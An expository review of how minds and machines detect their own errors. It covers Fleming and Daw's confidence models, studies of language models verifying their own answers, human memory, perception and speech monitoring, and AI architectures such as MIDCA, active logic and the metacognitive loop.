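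The rater's calculation depends on beliefs about how noisy the two states are and how strongly they are correlated. A rater who wrongly assumed the states were independent would report 0.42 in the example instead of 0.34. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, such mistaken beliefs were enough to cause systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, likewise holds that confidence in one's decisions depends on a possibly inaccurate model of one's own cognitive system. The second-order model comes closer to Nelson and Narens's requirement than the postdecisional model does, because the rater makes a new estimate of the decision state on every trial.

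### How the models fit inside one another

The first-order model is the postdecisional model without the later evidence. The postdecisional model is a special case of the second-order model, in which the confidence state already contains all the information about the dots that the decision state could provide.

This is because the true direction drops out of the formula for $m_d$ when $\rho = \sigma_{conf}/\sigma_{act}$. For a given confidence state, the choice is then equally probable whichever way the dots are moving, so it adds no information and cancels from the calculation. The postdecisional model meets this condition. When its confidence state is halved to have mean $d$, like the decision state, its noise is $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$ and its correlation with the decision state is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The first-order model also meets the condition, because its two states have equal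 noise and a correlation of 1.

In the postdecisional case, the choice is uninformative only if the person remembers the earlier evidence perfectly. If that evidence fades before they rate their confidence, the choice preserves information they have forgotten. Fleming and Daw therefore expect choices to affect confidence even in many systems that simply keep accumulating evidence.

### Separate parts, separate states and separate moments

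"Separate" can describe parts, moments or states here. Separate parts are different pieces of machinery, such as two brain areas or two networks. Separate moments are different times at which machinery runs, though it may be the same machinery each time. Separate states are internal conditions that can differ in what they indicate about the answer.

An ideal observer can detect its own error only if its decision and confidence states are separate. Fleming and Daw say that the states can be separated "over space and/or time", and their equations do not specify what produces them. The confidence state might belong to a parallel pathway, or it might be the later activity of the same neurons that made the decision. In these models, one organ can detect its own error if it has moved into a new state by the time it evaluates the choice, whereas Comte assumed that the observer had to be a second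 organ.

Separate parts and separate moments can produce separate states, but neither guarantees them. Two displays connected to one faulty thermometer are separate parts, but they will show the same wrong temperature. A calculator that repeats a sum a minute later will follow the same steps to the same answer.

Even a confidence state that differs from the decision state may be useless for detecting errors. Fleming and Daw mention that the confidence state could be a noisy readout of the decision state. Suppose it is only a copy with random error added, and the person has chosen "right". An ideal observer knows from the choice that the decision state was positive, and every positive decision state makes "right" more likely to be correct than "left". The noisy copy can change the observer's estimate of how positive the state was, but confidence is an average of probabilities that are all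 above one half, so it stays above one half. An observer who ignored the choice and relied only on the copy would report an error when the copy was negative, but switching answers in those cases would be wrong more often than right.

The confidence state must therefore carry information about the correct answer that the decision state did not contain. Mere difference is not enough.

### How a later forward pass can supply the second state

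In the multiplication from the first section, a transformer produces "58" from only the question and the earlier steps. Its later passes also take the answer as input and compute new hidden states, so one set of weights can produce two states at different times.

The new hidden states contain no new evidence about the world, since nothing outside the model has changed. Fleming and Daw's ideal observer draws every possible conclusion from a state at once, but a forward pass does limited computation and can miss what its input implies. The question always implied that 17 × 4 is 68, and a later pass that works through 10 × 4 and 7 × 4 can reach this answer even though an earlier pass did not. The extra computation plays the role that extra evidence plays in Fleming and Daw's model.

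Evaluating an answer can also be a different task from producing it. Kumaran and colleagues compare evaluating to recognition and producing to recall. A person who fails to recall a name may still recognise that the name they came up with is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that language models judge their answers from a state partly independent of the one that produced them. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, forms the basis of its stated confidence at the first token after the answer. Altering its hidden state at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the confidence it stated. In the study of error detection, a probe score from the position just after the answer correlated only weakly ($r = 0.21$) with the probability the model had given to the answer's tokens.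 Even with this partly independent state, the model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers when asked to verify them.

A transformer is also less restricted than the rater in the two-person example. A later pass can draw on earlier hidden states, which might give it access to both the chosen answer and the margin by which it was chosen. The transformer would then be closer to the observer with a confidence of 0.27 than to the one with 0.34.

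### What correlated errors cost

If the later pass tends to make the same mistakes as the earlier one, it will miss most of them. The table below applies the second-order model to two states, each with noise of 1, so 84% of choices are correct whatever the correlation between them. An error counts as detected if confidence falls below 0.5.

| Correlation between the two states | Share of errors detected |
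|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

The confidence state is equally accurate in every row. Only its overlap with the decision state changes, so a checker's accuracy on its own is not enough to predict how many of the system's errors it will catch. Fleming and Daw's simulations show the same decline. They also found that detection improves when the confidence state is less noisy, because it then indicates the true direction more reliably.

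When a network uses the same weights to produce and check an answer, the two passes are likely to share errors. If training has left the network with a false belief, it can give a wrong answer in one pass and approve it in the next because of that belief. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. The answers came from six models, and the judges did not know which model had given each one. Judges had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when they had produced it themselves, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that models tend to accept more wrong solutions when they are more similar to the model that produced them.

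The judges in *Verification Mirage* worked in a fresh context, so they had the answer but none of the hidden states from the pass that produced it. Shared weights were enough to bias them toward accepting their own errors. But the bias was probabilistic, and a judge can still detect some errors if the correlation between mistakes in answering and mistakes in judging is below 1. Separate weights may lower that correlation, but the theory does not require them.

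### Limits of the models

Fleming and Daw's equations describe an ideal observer choosing between two options. They leave out how a person learns the task or comes to know their own reliability, and they treat each state as a single number instead of following it through time. Fleming and Daw expect the approach to extend to memory and other kinds of decision, but the numbers above are not predictions about a language model.

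With more than two options, confidence below 0.5 no longer indicates an error. A system that gives its answer a probability of 0.4 and two alternatives 0.3 each still prefers its answer. It shows error detection when it rates another answer above the one it gave. Reports are also hard to interpret because people can set their own threshold for announcing a mistake. A cautious person might say "I think I got that wrong" at a confidence of 0.6, which a first-order system can also reach.

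As the evidence gets stronger, people's confidence ratings usually rise for correct choices and fall for errors. Fleming and Daw show that all three models produce this well-known pattern, so it does not distinguish between them, and the falling confidence does not prove that something has noticed the errors.

In the first-order model, confidence in errors falls as the evidence gets stronger because confidence depends on how far the decision state is from zero. Strong evidence rarely leads to an error, and when it does, the decision state has usually only just crossed to the wrong side. With noise of 1 and no evidence, the average distance from zero is 0.80 for both correct choices and errors. With an evidence strength of 1, it is 1.29 for correct choices and 0.53 for errors. Confidence therefore falls for errors even though the system never classifies any of them as wrong.

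Other observations are more informative.

| Observation | First-order | Postdecisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises with evidence for correct choices and falls for errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The system can judge its own choice to be wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
| Making the choice changes confidence | No | No | Yes |

All three models describe only monitoring. Fleming and Daw note that low confidence could prompt a system to correct its decision or deliberate further, but their equations include neither response. A system that had a confidence of 0.12 in its decision and did nothing in response would have detected its error but still fail the framework's requirement for control.

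## Whether people have a separate monitoring system

An ideal observer needs a second internal state to detect its own errors, but theory does not establish whether people have a separate part of the mind that supplies one. Psychologists have debated this in research on memory, perception and speech, and each field has its own candidate for the monitor and its own evidence.

### Hart's memory monitor and Koriat's alternative

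When people cannot recall an answer, their feeling of knowing usually predicts well whether they will recognise it later, as *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* (2016) notes. This is puzzling because they are judging something they could not retrieve.

In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart proposed that people have a special module with direct access to the memory store. As Koriat and Helstrup explain in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, the module checks whether the answer is there before the search begins, which saves people from searching for something they never learned. This would be a separate monitor in a strong sense, since its access to the store would not depend on retrieval. Hart's proposal easily explains accurate feelings of knowing, but not mistaken ones.

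Asher Koriat proposed instead that people infer what they know from whatever a memory search yields. A failed search usually turns up some clues, such as a few letters of the word or part of its meaning. The feeling of knowing grows with the number of clues and how easily they come to mind. Nothing marks the clues as right or wrong, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling as much as right ones.

In 1993, Koriat used nonsense strings of letters to test whether people have a separate monitoring system. Participants studied a string, reported as many of its letters as they could, and rated their chance of recognising the whole string among others. The ratings rose with the number of letters they reported, whether those letters were correct or wrong. When the number of letters was the same, participants gave higher ratings if they had started to recall sooner. If a separate monitoring system had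 simply checked whether the string was in memory, the wrong letters should not have raised the ratings.

On Koriat's account, feelings of knowing are usually accurate because most of what comes to mind is correct, so they should be inaccurate when most of it is wrong. Koriat tested this in 1995 with "deceptive" questions, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which bring mainly wrong information to mind. Among people who had failed to recall the answer, stronger feelings of knowing went with worse recognition. A faulty monitoring module might produce feelings unrelated to recognition, but it is hard to see why it would produce this reversed relationship.

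The wording of a question can also mislead people. In experiments by Lynne Reder and others, seeing some of the words in a question beforehand strengthened people's first, quick feeling of knowing without making them any more likely to recall or recognise the answer. Reder and Ritter found the same with arithmetic. Participants had to decide quickly whether to retrieve an answer or calculate it, and they chose retrieval more often when they had seen parts of the problem before, whether or not the answer was available. The false feeling therefore affected control as well as monitoring.

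Judgments made during learning show a similar gap. Koriat, Bjork, Sheffer and Bar asked people to study word pairs and predict how well they would recall them immediately, a day later or a week later. The predictions were the same for all three delays, although recall fell considerably. A second group estimated how many words learners would recall after each delay, and their estimates closely matched the first group's actual recall. People evidently know that they forget, but they don't use this knowledge when they judge an item by how easily they are processing it.

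These results count against Hart's module as the main source of the feeling of knowing, but they do not exclude some direct access to memory. Koriat (2002), in *Metacognition research*, notes that researchers designed such mismatches to reveal the mechanism, and that people's judgments are generally accurate. He adds that some researchers still defended direct access. *Building metamemorial knowledge over time* (2015), an eye-tracking study, found that people with stronger feelings of knowing looked sooner at the correct face in a later recognition test. It treats these quick looks as an indirect sign of access to the target, though partial retrieval could also explain them.

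In Koriat's account, people monitor their memory without a separate inspector. The amount and speed of the clues that come to mind are information about the search, and the resulting feeling affects what people do next. When Koriat and Morris Goldsmith let people choose which answers to volunteer, their choices correlated with their confidence at 0.95 or more on average. Koriat and Helstrup report that people relied heavily on their confidence even when it was a poor guide to accuracy. Because the clues are results of the search, anyone who was told them could draw the same inference, but it is harder for an outsider to know how easily they came to mind. The feeling of knowing therefore falls between Mill's direct knowledge and his knowledge by results.

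### Proust on monitoring without self-description

The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that an inference from clues can count as metacognition even if people don't think of it as being about their own memory. Many researchers define metacognition as knowing what one knows, which seems to require a concept of knowledge and a thought about another thought. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, Proust (2019) objects that this settles by definition a question that experiments should decide. She prefers a functional definition, based on Nelson and Narens, in which metacognition is a set of abilities for monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity.

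Proust calls a thought about another thought "second-order". Fleming and Daw's second-order model requires much less. Its confidence state only has to be distinct from the decision state and correlated with it, so a creature could fit the model without having any concept of a mind.

Proust distinguishes conceptual metacognition, which relies on beliefs about oneself and the task, from procedural metacognition, which relies on feelings produced by cues such as the speed of processing. Her evidence for the procedural kind comes partly from young children. In a 2013 experiment by Paulus, Proust and Sodian, children aged about three and a half learned which object went with which animal, then took a recognition test and rated their confidence on a row of five smileys. They rated their confidence no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the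 smileys that stood for high confidence when they had answered correctly.

Goupil and Kouider found signs of monitoring even in infants of 12 and 18 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after a delay the infant pointed to a box and searched it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so search time measured the infant's persistence. Persistence depended on both the delay and whether the infant had chosen correctly, as one would expect if it reflected confidence in the choice.

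Kepecs and colleagues studied a similar case in rats. They trained the rats to identify the main component of a mixture of odours, then delayed the reward by several seconds. During the delay, a rat could keep waiting or give up and start a new trial. Rats given the same mixture chose correctly on some trials and wrongly on others, and their willingness to wait differed between the two. A learned association between a smell and a reward cannot explain this difference, because the smell was the same. The activity of about a fifth of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted whether the choice had been correct.

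These experiments support Proust's claim that monitoring does not require self-description, but they do not show that the monitor is separate. The same odour can produce a different internal state on each trial, and in a first-order model the states behind errors tend to lie closer to the boundary between the options. A rat could therefore give up sooner after errors just by waiting according to the strength of its decision state, without a second state. The rats do meet the framework's requirement for control, because their uncertainty changed what they did.

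### Metacognitive noise

Perception researchers have looked for a separate monitor by measuring the errors it would add. They usually start from signal detection theory, in which each stimulus produces some amount of internal evidence. Someone deciding which of two squares contains more dots says "right" if the evidence exceeds a criterion and "left" otherwise. To express confidence, they need further criteria on either side of the first, and report high confidence when the evidence lies beyond one of these.

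People's confidence ratings are usually less informative than their decisions, though the two would be equally informative if the ratings used the same evidence without any loss. Researchers explain the shortfall by metacognitive noise, random variation that affects the rating but not the decision. In one version of this explanation, the confidence criteria shift from trial to trial while the decision criterion stays fixed.

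The effect appears in a person's sensitivity, which measures how well their responses separate the two kinds of stimulus:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. Suppose the evidence averages 0.5 when the right square has more dots and $-0.5$ when the left one does, with a standard deviation of 1. A person with a fixed criterion of 1 for a confident "right" gives that response on 31% of right trials and 7% of left trials, so $d'$ is 1. If the criterion is 0.2 on half the trials and 1.8 on the other half, the rates become 36% and 13%, and $d'$ falls to 0.78. The person sees the dots just as well as before, but their unstable criterion wastes some of the information.

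Some researchers took metacognitive noise as evidence of two systems. They reasoned that noise affecting confidence ratings but not decisions must enter in a later system that evaluates the output of the first. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, tested another explanation. In an ordinary decision, a person only has to say which side the evidence favours, but to rate their confidence they also have to judge how strong the evidence is. Judging strength might be noisier even if one system does both.

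Zheng and colleagues therefore needed ordinary decisions that also depended on the strength of the evidence. They recruited 319 people online and showed them two squares for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85. Participants always said which square had more dots. In one condition, they then rated their confidence as low (a 50–75% chance of being right) or high (75–100%). The other four conditions replaced the rating with an expectation cue or a reward cue, shown before or after the dots. The expectation cue could tell participants that one side was three times more likely to be correct, and the reward cue could offer three points for a correct answer on one side and one point on the other.

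These cues create the same threshold as a high-confidence rating. Suppose a correct "left" answer is worth three points and a correct "right" answer is worth one. If the dots make "right" correct with probability $p$, choosing "right" earns $p$ points on average and choosing "left" earns $3(1-p)$. "Right" is the better choice only if $p$ is above 0.75, which is also where high confidence begins. A cue that makes the left side three times more likely has the same effect, because the evidence for "right" has to outweigh odds of three to one against it.

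To compare the conditions, Zheng and colleagues rescored the confidence ratings as if they were cued decisions. They counted a high-confidence "right" as "right" and every other response as "left" and, separately, a high-confidence "left" as "left" and every other response as "right". Sensitivity was lower at the shifted criteria than at the neutral one in all five conditions. The drop was largest for confidence (95% interval 0.32 to 0.43) and smallest for reward cues that came after the dots (0.03 to 0.19).

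Participants set their criteria further from neutral when rating confidence, which could explain this result without a noisier system for confidence. In the model Zheng and colleagues used, a criterion varies more the further it is from neutral, so a larger shift produces a larger drop even if the underlying noise is the same. When they fitted this model to the data, they found no significant difference in noise between any two conditions.

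The result weakens the argument that noise is evidence of two systems, but it does not show that there is only one. Each person completed only 100 to 150 trials per condition, which makes individual estimates of noise unreliable, and each comparison between conditions included only 68 to 98 people. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that equal amounts of noise can have different causes. For example, people might ignore a cue on some trials, while something else disturbs their confidence ratings.

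### Brain signals for choices and confidence

Recordings of brain activity provide better evidence that confidence and choice are partly separate. In *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart (2021) recorded electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) while 20 people watched sequences of tilted patterns and decided which of two overlapping sets of orientations the patterns came from. At first, participants answered whenever they felt ready. They then saw the same sequences replayed at different lengths, and the longest version contained at least four more patterns than they had previously waited for.

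The extra patterns hardly improved the choices. In the model that fitted the data best, people privately settled on an answer and ignored later evidence when choosing, but the later patterns still affected their confidence ratings. Likewise, in the EEG recordings, a signal that tracked the evidence for the choice weakened once people had settled on an answer, while one tracking the evidence for confidence continued. The researchers traced this second signal to the superior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, and to the orbitofrontal cortex.

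The separation was only partial, because the choice and the rating relied on the same noisy perception of each pattern. This is close to Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model, in which confidence combines the original evidence with later evidence. The model also needed extra noise for the ratings. Zheng and colleagues' explanation could apply here, since participants used a four-point scale that required them to judge strength, but it would not explain why the ratings were affected by patterns that did not affect the choices.

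Other neural evidence is mixed. Balsdon and colleagues cite experiments in which disrupting parts of the prefrontal cortex made confidence less accurate but left decisions largely intact, though some of these effects have been hard to replicate. They also cite recordings in which the neurons that coded an animal's decision also predicted its confidence, which suggests that confidence can be a by-product of deciding.

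### Monitors for speech

Speakers often catch their own slips, sometimes before saying them aloud. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt proposed that they do this with the system they use to understand other people's speech. In his perceptual loop theory, which Nozari (2020) describes in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, speakers listen to both their spoken words and their inner speech, and compare what they hear with what they meant to say. If the two differ, they can stop and correct themselves.

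In Levelt's theory, the monitor is separate from the machinery that produces speech, but it is not a dedicated meta-level. The same comprehension system that does object-level work when it interprets other people's sentences also checks the speaker's own. Levelt saw this as an advantage because the theory needed no extra device for detecting errors.

An earlier theory by John Laver placed a small monitor at each stage of speech production to compare that stage's output with the correct target. But a stage that already has the correct target should have produced it in the first place. Nozari accepts this criticism, and in 2011 she, Dell and Schwartz proposed a monitor that needs no target.

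Their account starts from the competition between words. When someone names a picture of a cat, "cat" normally becomes much more active than related words such as "dog". If the two are almost equally active, the speaker is more likely to say the wrong one. This closeness, which Nozari calls conflict, can therefore signal an error without identifying the right word. She compares it to a smoke detector, which reacts to smoke without knowing what a fire is.

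A measure of conflict has to reflect how close the two activations are. Some models multiply them, but Nozari points out that the product is 0.09 both for activations of 0.3 and 0.3, where conflict is greatest, and for activations of 0.1 and 0.9, where there is very little. A further process must determine how much conflict is too much. In Nozari's account, regions in the frontal part of the brain receive the conflict signal and increase control over the part of the system that needs it. The evidence of an error therefore arises within speech production, but mechanisms outside it may respond to that evidence.

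Researchers can compare the two theories by studying people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. If people catch errors through comprehension, patients who understand speech better should notice more of their own mistakes. But some patients understand speech well and miss their errors, while others understand it poorly and still notice them. In her dissertation, *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (2011), Nozari found that patients' ability to detect errors correlated strongly with a model's estimate of their production skills, but not significantly with their comprehension.

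The relation was also specific to the kind of error. In 29 patients, detection of semantic errors, such as "dog" for "cat", depended on the estimated strength of the connections between meanings and words. The strength of the connections that supply a word's sounds predicted how well patients caught phonological errors, such as "cap" for "cat", but not semantic ones. A later study of 62 children also found the expected relation for semantic errors.

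Ardi Roelofs, who defends the comprehension account in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (2020), objected that the patients had rejected words they had already spoken, so they might have caught the errors by hearing them. Nozari replied that a listener receives only the finished word, so hearing alone would not explain why each kind of error depended on its own part of the production system. This is a good reply, but the evidence is still correlational. Nozari warns that such correlations depend on statistical power, on how researchers code the responses, and on how willing patients are to risk rejecting a correct word.

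Nozari also points to patients who reject a word without offering a replacement. In a study by Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz, these "negations" were much more common for semantic errors (38%) than for phonological ones (8%). Negations show that people can detect an error without having the correct word, but they do not rule out Levelt's monitor, which compares speech with the intended meaning. A patient who is trying to name a cat and hears themselves say "dog" can notice the mismatch even if they still can't find the word "cat".

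Negations do not require a second internal state either. When several words compete, a single state can show that the leading word is probably wrong without identifying a better one. Nozari also describes a version of her model that compares activations at two moments. If "cat" was more active at first but "dog" has overtaken it, the change suggests an error. Both states come from the same set of word representations.

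Typing experiments test whether people have to be aware of an error before they correct it, as Levelt's theory requires. In work that Nozari reports, participants were unaware of 10–20% of the errors they corrected. When they could not see their typing, an electrical brain response associated with errors followed both noticed and unnoticed mistakes. This counts against Levelt's version of comprehension-based monitoring, but Roelofs argues in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) that such theories are defined by their use of the comprehension system, and that conscious checking is optional.

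Nozari thinks speakers probably use several monitors. Comprehension is well suited to judging whether a sentence fits the audience, while conflict can signal a poor word choice. The brain can monitor speech movements by comparing the sounds and sensations it expects with those it receives. On this view, only some speech monitoring uses separate machinery.

### How dissociations can mislead

Much of the case for separate monitors rests on dissociations, in which confidence changes while performance stays the same, or the reverse. Zheng and colleagues note that models with a single system can often reproduce such results, so a dissociation does not by itself show that something has affected the monitor alone.

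Suppose evidence for the correct answer averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. A person answers correctly whenever the evidence is above zero, and reports high confidence whenever it is above 1.5 or below −1.5. Now suppose a brighter display doubles both the average and the standard deviation, while the person keeps the same criteria.

| | Original display | Brighter display |
|---|---|---|
| Average evidence for the correct answer | 1 | 2 |
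| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 84% | 84% |
| High-confidence answers | 31% | 64% |

Confidence has roughly doubled with no change in accuracy, although one internal state produced both the answer and the rating. A brain injury could similarly appear to have damaged a separate monitor even if there was none. If the injury made a person's confidence criteria less stable, their ratings would become less accurate while their simple choices stayed the same.

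Even if people who judge their memory well also judge their perception well, they may not use one monitor for both. Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues point out in *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory* that attention, mood or arousal could improve both performance on the tasks and the judgments. The two kinds of judgment would then improve and worsen together even if each had its own monitor.

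A more informative test is whether confidence uses evidence that the choice did not. In Balsdon and colleagues' experiment it did, because the later patterns still changed people's confidence after they had stopped influencing the choice. A shift in criteria cannot produce that result, but the neurons that produced the choice could if they kept working afterwards.

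## Programs with and without a meta-level

Researchers have to infer from behaviour and brain recordings whether human self-monitoring uses separate machinery. They have less to infer about a program, because its designers know how they built it. Computer scientists have built some programs with a separate meta-level and others in which a single process does all the reasoning, including the reasoning about itself.

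### A scheme with three levels

In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja (2008) proposed a general scheme for programs that reason about their own reasoning. At the ground level, the program acts in its environment. At the object level, it perceives the results and chooses what to do next. The meta-level monitors and controls the reasoning at the object level, much as the object level does with the environment. The upper two levels match Nelson and Narens's, and Cox and Raja added the ground level.

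In this scheme, the meta-level often controls how long a program plans. Some planners quickly produce a rough plan and then keep improving it, so the meta-level has to decide whether more planning is worth the delay. Cox and Raja's example of monitoring is Meta-AQUA, a program that reads stories and tries to explain unusual events in them. It records its decisions as it reads, and when an explanation fails, it examines the record to find out why and sets goals for what to learn.

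The scheme may be too broad. *Review of Metareasoning*, which discusses a 2011 collection edited by Cox and Raja, applies it to Deep Thought, a chess computer that searched some lines of play more deeply than others. The moves are the ground level, evaluating possible continuations is the object level, and choosing which ones to search further is the meta-level. People don't usually call this metareasoning, and the review asks how Deep Thought differs from the programs in the book. Nelson and Narens's requirement for a model suggests an answer. Some programs represent their own reasoning, but a chess program could choose where to search using only features of the positions.

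### MIDCA and its record of reasoning

*Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version of the program MIDCA, the "metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture", to have a complete meta-level. At the object level, MIDCA perceives the world, interprets what it perceives, checks whether it has reached its goals, commits to new ones, plans and acts. After each of these phases, the meta-level runs a full cycle of its own.

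The meta-level works on a trace of the object level's activity,

$$\tau = \langle s_0, \alpha_1, s_1, \alpha_2, s_2, \ldots, \alpha_n, s_n \rangle,$$

in which mental states $s$ alternate with mental actions $\alpha$. Each mental state has seven entries: the current goal, the list of pending goals, the current plan, the program's picture of the world, the discrepancies it has found, the explanations it has produced and its last action in the world. A mental action, such as planning or explaining, reads or changes these entries.

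MIDCA also stores expectations about its mental actions. Each one specifies what should be in memory before and after the action. For example, memory should contain a goal before planning and a plan afterwards. If there is no plan, the meta-level can detect that the expectation has failed without information about the plan's purpose.

Cox and colleagues tested MIDCA in a simulated garden, where it had to kill invasive plants with herbicide and preserve native ones. MIDCA had no information that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. Suppose it sprays an invasive plant and the native plant next to it dies. The object level detects a discrepancy in the world and tries to explain it but cannot. The trace then contains the discrepancy and the attempt but no explanation, so an expectation about reasoning has failed. If MIDCA had detected another gardener spraying the native plant,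 the object level would have had an explanation and the meta-level would have had nothing to correct.

The meta-level then searches a library of explanations for failures of this kind. It finds one that fits, in which the program sprayed, nobody else was nearby, and the program's knowledge of spraying is incomplete. So the meta-level adopts the goal of learning about spraying and runs a learning algorithm on examples from the failed plans. The algorithm might find that spraying a square also affects the square to the north. MIDCA adds this effect to its description of spraying, which all its later plans use. In other situations, the meta-level can switch to a different planning method or change the program's goals.

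MIDCA meets the core requirements of the monitoring-and-control framework. The trace provides monitoring, and the new description of spraying counts as control of the mechanism because it makes the object level plan differently for the same garden. The meta-level has a model of the possible mental states and of how each mental action changes them, but none of the seven entries in a mental state describes the meta-level. The levels take turns instead of running simultaneously, but the meta-level still intervenes during the task.

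In two experiments with 2,000 random gardens each, MIDCA achieved more of its goals than a standard planner that tried to remove every invasive plant. But the standard planner could not learn, so the experiments do not show how much of the difference came from the meta-level and how much from learning. Cox and colleagues consider it problematic to compare MIDCA with a program that learns without metacognition, because they count deliberate learning as metacognitive. They also concede that metacognition may not need a separate software module.

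### Active logic

Active logic has no separate module for monitoring its own reasoning. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) introduced an early form, step-logic, in *Reasoning Situated in Time I* so that a program could go on reasoning when its beliefs conflicted. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so a program with inconsistent beliefs could conclude anything. Some designers had added a separate device that noted contradictions and revised beliefs while the main reasoning paused. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis objected that resolving a conflict requires the same knowledge as any other reasoning. For example, a program has to reason about birds to settle whether a particular bird can fly.

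An active-logic program stores its current beliefs as a list of sentences and reasons in numbered steps. At each step, it applies its rules to the previous list to produce a new one. The rules below include inheritance and contradiction handling as they appear in *On the reasoning of real-world agents* (Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues).

| Rule | If the list at step $i$ contains | The list at step $i+1$ contains |
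|---|---|---|
| Clock | Now($i$) | Now($i+1$) |
| Modus ponens | $A$ and $A \to B$ | $B$ |
| Contradiction | $P$ and $\neg P$ | Contra($P$, $\neg P$, $i$) |
| Inheritance | $A$ | $A$, unless $A$ is Now($i$) or the list at step $i$ also contains $\neg A$ |

Suppose a program believes that today is Monday, that the museum is closed on Mondays and that the museum is open today.

| Step | Beliefs |
|---|---|
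| 1 | Now(1), Monday, Monday $\to \neg$Open, Open |
| 2 | Now(2), Monday, Monday $\to \neg$Open, Open, $\neg$Open |
| 3 | Now(3), Monday, Monday $\to \neg$Open, $\neg$Open, Contra(Open, $\neg$Open, 2) |

The beliefs at step 1 are already inconsistent, but no rule responds until the program derives a direct contradiction. Modus ponens produces $\neg$Open at step 2. At step 3, the contradiction rule records the clash, and the inheritance rule copies neither Open nor $\neg$Open. Modus ponens then derives $\neg$Open again because its premises were still on the list, so only Open disappears.

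The program has not determined which belief was true. If the museum had opened specially that Monday, the program would have dropped the correct one. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis recognised that when two contradictory beliefs both follow from other beliefs, the program has to trace where the two came from as well as stop copying them.

The same machinery derived $\neg$Open and recorded the contradiction. In both cases, a rule matched a pattern in the previous list and added a sentence to the next. Perlis (2008) says in *There's no me in meta* that these inferences seem to be on different levels only to people who have learned to look for levels, typically in a logic class.

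Active logic can still have a meta-level in the relational sense, because the Contra sentence is about the program's beliefs and not about the museum. Whether that sentence controls anything depends on the version of the logic. In the 1990 version, the inheritance rule dropped two conflicting beliefs only after a Contra sentence had appeared, so the record of the contradiction caused their removal. In the version above, the conflict itself blocks inheritance, so the Contra sentence affects the program only if another rule uses it, perhaps to start a search for the cause of the conflict. Without such a rule, the Contra sentence would be like Nelson and Narens's spy, who gathers information but changes nothing.

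*Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world* (Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, 2008) describes reasoning with beliefs and reasoning about beliefs as two modes of a single process, but its mathematics uses one language for facts about the world and another for facts about the agent. "John is happy" and "John is not happy" cannot both be true, but an agent can believe both. A consistent description of such an agent therefore has to be about its beliefs. The two levels differ in what their sentences are about, but the same mechanism handles both.

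In active logic, a program's self-knowledge is always one step late. At step 6, the program can conclude that it did not believe something at step 5, but it cannot conclude this at step 5. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis point out that adding the conclusion to the list of beliefs for step 5 would change the list it describes. Mill similarly replied to Comte that people can observe a mental act just after it has ended.

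The delay can cause errors, but it also helps to resolve them. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis give the example of someone who concludes that they have no brother because they know of none and would know if they had one. Suppose a program reasons this way just as it is deriving from other beliefs that it does have a brother. It will reach both conclusions, one step apart, and then record a contradiction. The belief in a brother survives because its premises are still on the list, while the opposite conclusion relied on the program not knowing of a brother, which is no longer true.

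### Why Perlis also built a separate monitor

Perlis and others later designed the metacognitive loop, a module that monitors another program, its host. In *The Metacognitive Loop*, Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues describe how the module detects when the host's behaviour departs from expectations, assesses the likely cause and guides the host towards a response.

The metacognitive loop was meant to make programs less brittle. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a robot hit a chain-link fence that it could not detect and stayed there with its wheels spinning. Designers cannot foresee every failure, but Haidarian and colleagues argue that a few general responses cover most of them, such as trying again, asking for help, making small random changes or giving up. Since almost any program might need these responses, it made sense to put them in a module that could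 work with many host programs. *The metacognitive loop I* also gives a reason from neuroscience, citing Nelson's 1996 article for evidence that the frontal lobe has a specialised role in metacognition.

The 1990 objection to a separate device does not apply here, because the module needs little knowledge of the host's subject. It recommends a response, such as checking the data, and the host carries it out. The module would not decide whether a bird can fly, for example. One test used a host program that took spoken-style commands about trains. A user would ask it to send "the Boston train" to New York. After the program moved a train, the user would say "No" and repeat the command. The original program sent the same train again. With the module, it treated the repetition as a sign that it had chosen the wrong train, so it picked another.

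Another test used learning programs in an 8 × 8 grid with rewards in two of the squares. After 10,000 moves, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards. When the change was large, even a very simple module helped the programs recover better. It only counted failed expectations and made the programs relearn everything. A more selective module did better overall but worse after some medium-sized changes.

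Haidarian and colleagues used active logic to implement the loop, so Perlis did not have to give up active logic to build a separate monitor. A system can therefore have a separate monitor that itself reasons on one level. Cox, Oates and Perlis compared the loop with Meta-AQUA in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, as part of the work that led to MIDCA.

### Ladders and loops

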